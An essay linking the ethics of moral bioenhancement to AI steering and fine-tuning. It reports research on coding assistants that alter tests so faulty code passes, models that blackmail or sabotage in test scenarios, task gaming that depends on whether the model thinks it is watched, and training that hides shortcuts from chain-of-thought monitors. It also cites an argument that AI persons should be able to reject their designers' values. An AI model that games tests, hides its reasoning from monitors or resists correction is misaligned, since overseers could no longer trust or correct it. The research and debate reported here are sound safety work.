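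They might first point out that adults have to make decisions for a child who cannot yet reason, but nobody has to make them for James, who is an adult. This is a good reason not to drug other adults for their own improvement, but it doesn't give James a reason to refuse a drug he has chosen himself.

The best reply is that education leaves its results open to later criticism. Parents who punish hitting usually explain the rule when the child is older, and the adult can then ask whether it was a good rule. James's upbringing, for example, gave him racist attitudes, which he learned to see as a bias. A drug gives James no reason that could later turn out to be bad, so he seems to have nothing to re-examine.

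But James's upbringing was less open to criticism than this suggests. He recognised the bias but the feelings stayed, which is why he needs the drug. He could also criticise the drug's effects much as he criticised his upbringing. He would know why he took it, could compare his sentences before and after, and could stop taking it if he found he had been wrong. He might come to understand fairness better by practising it. *Moral Neuroenhancement* cites David Wasserman's suggestion that acting on good motives can deepen a person's moral understanding, which resembles Aristotle's view that people come to know the good by being good.

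A drug would prevent later criticism if it made James unable to doubt his new attitudes, or if he never learned that he had taken it. Indoctrination can do the same by teaching children that doubting is a sin. Interventions that allow later criticism do differ morally from those that prevent it, but this doesn't separate drugs from lessons, because some drugs allow criticism that some lessons prevent. The difference also fits Levy's principle, because whether James can still question a change is part of how the change affects him.

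### Wronging someone and failing to track reasons

People who object that drugs bypass a person's reasons can mean two things. They can mean that this wrongs the person, who is able to judge for himself and entitled to do so. They can also mean that the resulting conduct does not respond to reasons, so it will go wrong in new situations. Harris makes both objections, the first when he warns of lost liberty and the second when he describes how sympathy could have misled the people of Eyam.

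The complaint that the drug wrongs James depends largely on consent. If a court official secretly put it in his coffee, the official would wrong him even if every sentence James passed afterwards were fair. James could reasonably say that he would have taken it if anyone had asked. If he takes it himself, knowing what it does, it is hard to see how anyone has wronged him.

A critic might answer that the new James is not fully himself. On some theories of free choice, Pugh explains, a desire that arises by bypassing a person's capacity for reason is not authentically his, even if he is happy to have it. Such theories are attractive because a victim of brainwashing may be content. David DeGrazia proposes a less demanding test, on which a desire is authentic if the person identifies with it and that identification does not come mainly from influences he would find alienating on careful reflection.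 James would probably pass this test, though most victims of brainwashing would not. But on the stricter theories, James's racial aversion is not authentic either, because it arose in childhood without any help from his reason. Removing it would therefore take away nothing that was truly his.

A comparison of two imaginary drugs shows that the complaint about tracking reasons has nothing to do with consent. Suppose that a certain offence deserves 24 months in prison, and that James's aversion leads him to add 6 months when the defendant is African-American. Drug A removes the aversion. Drug B leaves it in place but shortens his sentences for all African-American defendants by an average of 6 months. After taking one of the drugs, he sentences an African-American man who reminds him of an old friend and for whom he feels no aversion.

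| Defendant | No drug | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| African-American, triggers the aversion | 24 + 6 = 30 months | 24 months | 24 + 6 − 6 = 24 months |
| African-American, does not trigger it | 24 months | 24 months | 24 − 6 = 18 months |

The drugs would seem equally good in a test that included only the first two defendants. The third case shows the difference, because with drug A the length of the sentence depends on the offence, while with drug B two errors happen to cancel out in the usual cases. If James freely chose drug B, nobody would have wronged him, but his sentencing would still be unreliable. The official with the coffee would wrong James by giving him drug A, even though it would make his sentencing fair.

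Focquaert and Schermer define moral enhancement so that it must track reasons. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom responding to reasons requires both recognising them and being able to act on them. If a drug made a psychopath more fearful, he might commit fewer crimes without understanding any better why crime is wrong. Focquaert and Schermer call this behaviour control, although they allow that it could be justified. But a drug that reduced impulsiveness in someone who already understood right and wrong could be a moral enhancement. On this view, drug A would count as an enhancement for James, but it might merely control the behaviour of a judge who could not see why race should be irrelevant to a sentence. Specker and colleagues found in their review that other writers disagree about whether changed behaviour is enough for moral enhancement.

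Even drug A cannot give James moral understanding he lacks. Suppose the court considers setting bail by postcode in a city where most African-Americans live in a few districts. A judge who understands why racial bias is unjust may notice that the policy would reintroduce that bias in another form. James may notice too, because he understood the injustice before he took the drug, but the drug will not help him notice. Removing an emotion can let someone use understanding he already has, but he has to gain any further understanding through something else, such as argument or experience.

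Harris also suspects that the improvement would be superficial even if every sentence were right. In *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth*, Douglas rejects three Kant-inspired arguments that direct interventions do less than deliberation for the moral worth of a person's conduct, even when both improve the conduct equally. James's case gives Douglas some support. James would take the drug because he thinks his bias is unjust, so the fairness of his later sentences would not be accidental.

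Experiments would be needed to find out whether a real drug acts like drug A or drug B. The propranolol study of racial bias doesn't show this, because it measured how quickly people sorted faces and words. Researchers would need to ask people to decide cases in which the relevant reasons vary independently of the defendant's race and of the feelings he arouses, and then check which of these influence the decisions.

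## Whether steering and fine-tuning bypass a model's reasons

Drug B made James's sentences fair in the usual cases but unfair in an unusual one. An edit to an AI model could fail in the same way. That failure would matter whether or not the model is a moral patient, because the objection is that the model's behavior doesn't track reasons, not that anyone has mistreated the model.

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise relevant reasons and to change one's judgement or conduct when those reasons change. Developers can test how a language model's conduct changes, though whether the model recognises anything is open to debate. A reasons-responsive model's conduct should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant facts change.

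Suppose a coding assistant often alters the tests for its programs so that faulty programs pass. Its developers want it to stop, because tests are meant to reveal faults. They could check in three situations whether its behavior responds to that reason.

1. The program fails a test because it has a fault. The assistant should repair the program and leave the test alone.
2. The program works, but the test contains a mistake, and the user asks for a correction. The assistant should edit the test.
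3. The program could pass by recognising the test's inputs and returning memorised answers. This leaves the test intact but still hides a fault, so the assistant should not do it.

An assistant that had merely become reluctant to edit tests would not change a test to make a faulty program pass. But it might also refuse to correct a mistaken test, and it could still write programs with memorised answers.

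### A fixed push

A fixed steering vector takes no account of the request. The software adds αv to the activation whether the test is mistaken or the program is faulty. But the model still processes the facts. If the two requests produce activations h₁ and h₂, the difference between them after steering is

(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

which is the same as before. At the steered layer, the model distinguishes the requests exactly as well as it did without steering. Only the strength of the case it needs for editing a test has changed.

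In a simplified example, an assistant edits a test whenever its activation along a "willingness to edit" direction is above 0. Only one of two versions of the assistant responds to the difference between a mistaken test and a faulty program.

| Assistant and request | No steering | Push of −2 | Push of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the difference: mistaken test | 3, edits (right) | 1, edits (right) | −1, refrains (wrong) |
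| Responds to the difference: faulty program | 1, edits (wrong) | −1, refrains (right) | −3, refrains (right) |
| Ignores the difference: mistaken test | 1, edits (right) | −1, refrains (wrong) | −3, refrains (wrong) |
| Ignores the difference: faulty program | 1, edits (wrong) | −1, refrains (right) | −3, refrains (right) |

Moderate steering corrects an assistant that already responds to the difference between a good test and a mistaken one. No amount of steering can correct an assistant that doesn't, because any steering that protects good tests also protects mistaken ones. Real models don't fit these two cases as neatly, especially at high steering strengths.

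Conditional steering could work more like drug A, which removed a distortion from James's judgement. For instance, an engineer might limit activity along Claude's "desperate" vector and leave the model alone when that activity is low. The software would still respond to the activity level rather than to the reason for protecting tests, but it might stop desperation from interfering with the model's response to that reason.

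### Whether models notice steering

A person who knows he has taken a drug can allow for its effects. Similarly, if a model could detect that it was being steered and allow for the effects, steering would bypass less of its reasoning.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. He told a model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the steering vector for a concept such as bread in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that the models could often report that something unusual had happened and name the concept. Naming the concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Detecting an injection requires the model's answer to depend on whether there was one.

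The same paper reports similar experiments on open models. With several wordings of the question, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B detected a modest share of injections and never reported one that had not happened. When the prompt didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms appeared. This second prompt is closer to ordinary use, where nobody warns the model about steering.

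The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. Before Gemma had any training as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo, detected injections reliably after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on examples of good answers. Some of the later training may also hide the ability. When the researchers suppressed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, detection at one steering strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model's denial is weak evidence that it has not registered a change.

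In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that these reports show introspection. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model could answer correctly by reacting to anything odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which only the prompt was odd, such as one telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

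Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the models cannot introspect. Their example of a simple alternative is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Such a rule could detect steering reliably without representing anything about the model's own thinking. The distinction matters for whether the model can correct for steering, because detecting that something is odd does not identify which of its inclinations to distrust.

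Even accurate detection may not help a model resist steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected concepts. Before the training, the models detected at most 8.1 per cent of injections. Afterwards, the best one detected 95.5 per cent and named the concept in 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often than before the training, and the rate for Gemma 2 9B rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent.

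Part of that increase arose because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, whereas the trained ones remained fluent enough to give the wrong answer. The training also had the side effect of weakening one model's refusals of harmful requests. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa found no sign that the models used what they detected to correct their answers. They suggest that the computation behind the report does not feed back into the rest of the answer.

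A model can also resist steering without detecting it. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. In the comments, the author suggests that larger models may store facts in more places, so the correct answer survives without the model being aware of any interference. The test is a poor guide to moral dispositions because it used a few factual questions and a very simple method, and the author thinks false facts are especially hard to induce by steering.

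In the same discussion, one participant likens a steered model to someone on LSD, who can recognise the effects and push back. Another replies that no drug makes a person believe that his name is Jonas Jarlsson, or talk about rabbits in every conversation. The second participant is right that steering differs from drugs in this way. Propranolol might make James less afraid, but a steering vector can also push a model towards a particular conclusion, as in the experiments with wrong answers, so that reasons have even less influence on what it concludes.

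### Good examples, with and without reasons

Fine-tuning on behaviour alone gives a model more information. If the examples include both faulty programs and mistaken tests, the programming assistant can learn to treat them differently. But many rules would fit the same examples. "Edit a test only when the user asks" and "never hide a fault" lead to the same actions in both cases and differ only when the program could pass the tests with memorised answers. Without an explanation, the assistant can take account of the developers' reason only by inferring it from what they chose to reward.

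Researchers at Anthropic compared training examples with and without reasons (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

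| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it resists and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final revision | 19% |

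The assistant acted correctly in every scenario in the second and third rows, so its actions don't explain the difference. The researchers obtained the fuller answers by giving Claude extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, which they removed before training. Limiting each dataset to 8,000 conversations produced similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference either.

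In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the test scenarios the assistant itself had to act. Training on the advice still worked about as well as training on the larger set of scenarios, though it used one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. This is some evidence that what the model learned carried over to new situations. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

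Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their results could be explained in other ways. The extra instructions changed which values the answers expressed as well as how much the assistant explained. The last row of the table also doesn't fit neatly into a simple contrast between reasons and behaviour, because the advice presumably already contained reasons before the final revision, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. So the quality of the answers, or their agreement with those principles, may matter more than whether they include an explanation.

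Fictional stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced misconduct, although they were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to the training tasks helped too, even though the tools were useless for those tasks. The stories included narration about why the characters acted as they did, but the researchers admit that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have been enough. The training may have changed the sort of character Claude plays without giving it a better grasp of reasons.

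### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has adopted this approach for its general-access models. In January 2026 it published a new 84-page constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* contrasts this document with the previous version, a list of standalone principles. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, illustrates the older approach with the example of choosing the least racist or sexist response. The new document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that Claude can apply the explanation where no listed principle fits.

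According to Anthropic, Claude also helps turn the constitution into training data by writing conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, producing responses in line with the constitution's values and ranking possible responses. The constitution's explanations can therefore affect the model's weights, and later conversations need not include them. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training.

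A model may be able to recite a reason without acting on it. To test for this, Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about the constitution. Models that remembered more of the documents also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about values and to blackmail less often. A large set of such documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. But the models answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think?" Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. An employee who can explain company policy but gives a different answer when asked for his own opinion has learned the policy without fully accepting it.

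Anthropic kept some firm rules, including a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). A firm rule doesn't track reasons in every case, since someone could in principle have a good reason for an exception. It may still be the better choice when mistakes would be catastrophic and many people would offer bad arguments for one.

Suppose users make 1,000 arguments for breaking a rule, and 10 of them are sound. A model that correctly judges 95 per cent of each kind would accept, on average, 9.5 sound arguments and 49.5 unsound ones, so more than four in five of the exceptions it made would be mistakes. A model can therefore have a good reason to stop weighing reasons in certain cases, much as a recovering gambler has a reason not to reconsider at the door of the casino.

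### Explanations that adjust weights

Training a model on explanations still changes the network directly. The training software makes the model more likely to write the explanation, and it would do the same if the explanation were nonsense. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes the constitution as an attempt to instil values by discussing their rationale with Claude. But the procedure that adjusts the weights has no step at which the model could reject a bad rationale, as a student in a discussion could.

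Claude does play some part. In the advice experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, compared them with the constitution and revised them, and the researchers then trained it on the result. This is a little like a person writing out an argument and rehearsing it until it becomes a habit. But the researchers chose the constitution, the instructions and the training, so Claude's part was closer to completing an exercise than to deciding what to believe.

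That doesn't show that the edited model's conduct fails to track reasons. James's drug gave him no reasons either, but it could leave him freer to act on the ones he had. Any lasting lesson changes something in the learner. Even talk therapy changes the brain, and a lasting lesson for a model without a separate memory usually changes its weights. So a change in weights isn't enough to show that an edit bypasses reasons in the sense that makes conduct unreliable.

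Whether training bypasses a model's reasons depends on whether the content of an explanation affects the model's later conduct in the right way. Developers could test this by training two copies of the programming assistant on identical actions with different explanations. One copy would learn not to edit tests because doing so hides faults, and the other because the files belong to another team. If the explanations work as reasons, the first copy should also avoid memorised answers, and the second should be more careful with that team's other files. If the two copies behave alike, the content of the explanations has made no difference.

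Kutasov and colleagues varied the values that the assistant expressed in training, such as honesty or deference to human decisions. But they compared the resulting models by their overall rates of misconduct, which cannot show whether each value affected behavior in the particular cases where it was relevant.

### Stated and actual reasons

Checking whether a model responds to reasons would be easier if its explanations could be trusted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. But this reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced the model. For example, steering Claude with "desperate" made it cheat more while its text stayed composed.

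Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

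If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

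The evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording is fairly good, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning. But this was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Similar accidents at other companies had less obvious effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a case in which OpenAI's grading software could read the reasoning of models in training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* is more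 critical. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such grading in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and Redwood Research argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning would reveal any intention to misbehave. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's reasons stay visible after accidental grading, though neither case shows that such grading always hides them.

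These results matter for training with explanations because it also rewards a model for what it writes about its reasons. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the explanations were part of the answer to the user, not private reasoning. Conduct in the test scenarios did improve, but the same training could still make a model's explanations better than its motives. A developer who took those explanations as evidence of success would partly be measuring how well the model repeats what it was taught.

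### Argument in the conversation

An argument reaches the model as text, so the model can compare it with the rest of the conversation. If a user explains that a test is mistaken, the programming assistant can check the claim, ask for more information or disagree. Neither a steering vector nor a change in the weights gives the model such a claim to check. Argument is therefore the clearest example of an indirect intervention on a model.

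However, not everything in a prompt is a reason. Singh and colleagues' instruction to be obsessed with a concept contained no argument for the obsession. Models may also yield to pressure, as when warm models accepted users' mistaken beliefs. To find out whether an argument worked as a reason, a developer has to check that a bad argument, delivered with the same confidence, works less well.

Models may also respond to the wrong considerations. *Why do models task game?* studies task gaming, where a model passes the check on a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether it would get points for partial success. A model whose conduct varies with such beliefs is responding to some reasons, as a burglar does when he avoids a guarded house. But the chance of getting caught has no bearing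 on whether a shortcut cheats the user, so a model that responded to the moral reasons would ignore it.

Some trained habits also persist despite instructions to the contrary. The same research found that DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code sometimes overrode explicit instructions to undo their work, or kept improving it after learning that nobody needed further improvements. An argument lasts only as long as the conversation unless the software stores it and supplies it again. Both limits give developers a practical reason to edit models even if they would prefer to persuade them.

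### What the complaint establishes

The complaint that an intervention doesn't track reasons applies to the four methods to different degrees. These judgments are inferences from the experiments, not conclusions the researchers drew about moral bioenhancement.

| Method | Verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering | Holds unchanged: the push is the same whatever the reasons | Steered models that notice the push and correct for it when it leads them astray |
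| Fine-tuning on behaviour alone | Holds in altered form: the model may learn a rule that fits the examples but not the reason behind them | Reliably good conduct in new cases where the reason and the likely wrong rules conflict |
| Fine-tuning on explanations | Holds in altered form, but with less force: the lessons spread further, perhaps for other causes | Two explanations of the same actions that lead to different and appropriate conduct in new cases |
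| Argument in the conversation | Fails as an objection to bypassing reasons, though the model may respond to bad ones | Good and bad arguments that persuade models equally often |

Even if steering bypasses a model's reasons, the steered model can still act on reasons. A model that already distinguishes the relevant cases can continue to do so under moderate steering, and slight steering may even improve its conduct. The good result then depends on reasons the model could already use, and developers have to check that steering hasn't made it ignore those reasons in other situations.

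The experiment with two explanations would be especially informative about fine-tuning. Both datasets would contain the same actions, so neither good examples nor a generally kinder character could account for a difference in the predicted direction. A positive result would show that developers can change a model's weights and still leave its conduct responsive to the reasons they gave, though not that the model understands morality as a person does.

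## Freedom to do wrong, and wrongs to the one who is edited

Even a drug that left someone's reasoning intact might take away their freedom to do wrong. John Harris argues that people need this freedom, because they earn no credit for good conduct if they couldn't have acted otherwise. Whether this matters for AI depends partly on whether a model is the kind of being that can lose anything.

### The freedom to fall

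In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) draws on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People often know what is right and fail to do it, and Harris thinks their freedom lies in being able to fail in this way. He argues that if a drug made wrongdoing impossible, people would do good things without being good, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He does not object to raising children to avoid hurting others, or to laws, which give people reasons to behave well but leave the choice to them. He considers the freedom to do wrong at least as precious as life.

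Pugh finds Harris's argument ambiguous. Harris sometimes says the freedom to fall matters because autonomy requires it, and sometimes because virtue does. He also leaves unclear whether he means freedom to act or freedom to choose. Locking someone in a cell stops him from committing burglary but may not stop him from wanting to, so it is not a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, which requires better motives.

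Many proposed drugs would remove neither freedom. James, the judge with a racist upbringing, could still pass an unfair sentence after taking a drug that removed his racial aversion. He would have lost only a temptation. If losing a temptation made people less free, anyone who overcame a bad habit would be less free too.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson answered Harris in 2012 with a thought experiment about a technology that really would make some wrongdoing impossible. The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. It does not interfere with ordinary decisions, including decisions to commit minor wrongs such as petty theft. But if someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

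Suppose Anna and Ben each have a rich uncle. Anna considers poisoning hers and rejects the idea because he has a right to live. Ben is about to decide to poison his when the machine changes his mind. Anna could not have chosen murder, because the machine would have stopped her, but it played no part in her decision. Persson and Savulescu argue, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that credit for a decision depends on what actually led to it, not on what would have happened otherwise. Anna therefore deserves as much credit as she would without the machine.

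Harris replied that Anna is like someone who doesn't know she is in a locked room, and who is certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that she cannot leave, but think she stays freely if she stays because she wants to. They add a person who could check the door but doesn't bother, because he wants to stay anyway. It would be odd if he stayed freely only when the door happened to be unlocked.

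This defends Anna's freedom but not Ben's. In *Enharrisment*, their later reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu accept that the God Machine undermines freedom and say it is not a moral enhancement as they understand the term. They still think it could be justified, because freedom must be balanced against other values. Harris compares living under the machine to slavery and objects that nobody could learn from their moral mistakes. They reply that people could still learn from wrongs such as tax evasion, and that whatever a torturer learns is not worth the harm to the victim.

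Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better living through chemistry* is harder to answer because it applies to Anna too. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination, by which a slave is unfree even if her master never interferes with her, because he could. Anna's decision may be her own, but she still lives under the power of whoever controls the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would also have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting the torture or killing of innocent people. That would protect victims from a bad majority, but it would also put part of the machine's power permanently beyond anyone's control.

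*Objections to the God machine thought experiment* questions whether the machine makes sense, given that beliefs, desires and intentions depend on one another. If the machine deletes only Ben's decision, he still wants the money and still believes that poison would get it, so he will probably reach the same decision a minute later. To stop him permanently, the machine would have to change his desires or beliefs, and then it would no longer be the minimal device that Savulescu and Persson described.

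### Virtue without temptation

A moral drug would more plausibly work by changing what people want, so that they no longer came close to choosing murder. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2011 that this would not reduce freedom, whichever theory of free will is correct. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine their choices, a drug that caused them to do what they think is right more often would leave them free. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no drug could be completely effective, because their freedom would limit its effect. The second argument is less convincing, because a drug might reduce the indeterminacy that this kind of freedom requires.

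Their comparison with ordinary good people is more persuasive. A thoroughly decent person finds some acts psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks her less free than someone who is regularly tempted. The philosopher David DeGrazia uses himself as an example. Because of his values, he could not stab a harmless stranger. Squeamishness isn't the reason, since he could probably stab an attacker to protect someone he loves. DeGrazia considers an act free when it comes from a person's own values in this way.

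DeGrazia also doubts that freedom always comes first. Specker and colleagues quote his warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom". He would accept a drug that reduced everyone's freedom by a quarter if it ended war and starvation.

Michael Hauskeller defends Harris's side in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017). He admits that a world without moral evil hardly seems worse than one in which people are free to do evil and some do. Preferring the second world means holding that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. Hauskeller defends this view, although it sounds like a contradiction.

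His subtitle mentions "the Little Alex problem", after the young criminal in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The state conditions Alex to feel sick at the thought of violence. Most readers feel that it has done something terrible to him, which supports Hauskeller. But Alex still wants to hurt people and can't, so he is more like Ben than like DeGrazia. Horror at his treatment is therefore a poor reason to object to a drug that removed the wish to hurt people. Those who value the freedom to do evil also need to explain why its victims should suffer for it.

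### What an AI would lose, and what others would

Harris's argument requires an agent who can act freely and deserve credit, and a machine might be one. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that more advanced models could become capable of free intentional action, on the view that free will is compatible with determinism. But losing the chance to earn credit is a loss to the model only if it has interests of its own, so this part of the objection holds only if the AI is a moral patient. Even then, DeGrazia's reply would still apply.

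Activation capping resembles the God Machine in that it intervenes only when a model drifts past a threshold. But engineers can also run an identical copy of the model without the cap, which nobody could do with Anna or Ben. If the cap never intervenes, the good conduct comes from the model's own dispositions, whereas a model that needs constant intervention is like Ben and will misbehave as soon as the cap fails. Even if a model can't deserve praise, developers have reason to care about this difference because they need to know how much they are relying on the cap.

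Other people also have an interest in whether an AI can refuse a bad order. This ability is different from the freedom to fall, because a model that never wants to poison anyone can refuse a request to do so without having a capacity for evil. A model that cannot disobey is dangerous because its conduct is only as good as its instructions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a general needs 100 officers for a coup and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that they all comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If copies of a single model replace them, the copies will probably all comply or all refuse, so the chance that they all comply could be close to 95 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but the general would still be much more likely to meet a refusal from 100 officers than from copies of one model.

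Anthropic recognises this danger in its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may decline to take part, but Anthropic also asks it not to use deceit or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown, since a model with bad judgement could refuse good orders as well as bad ones.

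Harris's objection thus holds in altered form for edits that make a model more obedient, because a model's refusals protect everyone else whether or not the model has any interests. The objection doesn't count against an edit that only makes a model less inclined to cheat or deceive.

### Emma

Some objections concern harm to the model itself. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while aligning an AI's goals with human ones, if the AI deserves moral consideration. They think a system deserves such consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient, so their argument doesn't require proof that an AI is conscious.

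Their example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a fictional company, OpenMind, builds in about 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. She becomes conscious and at least as capable as an ordinary adult. To make her safe, OpenMind puts her in simulated situations and sometimes tricks her into thinking she has escaped. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It induces stress or fear when she has certain thoughts, until she stops having them, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. She ends up with the values OpenMind chose, and they feel like her own.

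One of the ten wrongs is "wrongful brainwashing", the deliberate and systematic manipulation of Emma's beliefs and goals. For instance, when she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief so that she won't fight back. Doing this to a human would generally be wrong, so Bradley and Saad challenge developers to avoid it or justify it.

OpenMind might say that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not have existed otherwise. Bradley and Saad borrow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't excuse the theft by pointing out that he once helped her get a large pay rise. A happy life for the finished Emma also can't make up for what happened to earlier copies that the company deleted.

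OpenMind might also say that the alternative is worse, because a less scrupulous rival would build emulations first or because an unaligned Emma would endanger humanity. The first excuse is partly self-fulfilling, since every company that relies on it speeds up the race. The second is stronger, since people may quarantine an innocent traveller who carries a deadly disease. But OpenMind made Emma knowing the danger, whereas the quarantine officers did not create the traveller or give him the disease. Bradley and Saad claim only that aligning such a system is difficult to justify, not that it could never be justified.

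Emma is a clear case because Bradley and Saad made her so much like a person. It is harder to say which changes to a less humanlike mind would count as brainwashing. Deleting a belief so that its owner won't resist mistreatment is an obvious example. If a model had described its tendency to flatter as a fault, reducing that tendency would be closer to giving James his drug, provided the description counted as agreement.

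### Willing servants

Developers might try to avoid brainwashing by building a mind that wants to serve from the start. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends building such minds. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order, and argues that it would be permissible to order people who want above all else to serve us. He also compares such servants to employees, arguing that if a human can reasonably decide that he enjoys washing dishes for a living, a designer may build an AI that would think it over and reach the same conclusion.

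*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) rejects this for any AI with humanlike moral standing. Its main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is intelligent and affectionate, and wants nothing more than to help the girl she belongs to. Her existence makes nobody in the story unhappy. Schwitzgebel still calls her creation an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence to see that she matters as much as a human but not the emotional capacity to value herself accordingly.

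His argument has two premises.

1. A safe and aligned AI cannot reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. An AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.

It follows that no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned. He calls an AI "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals.

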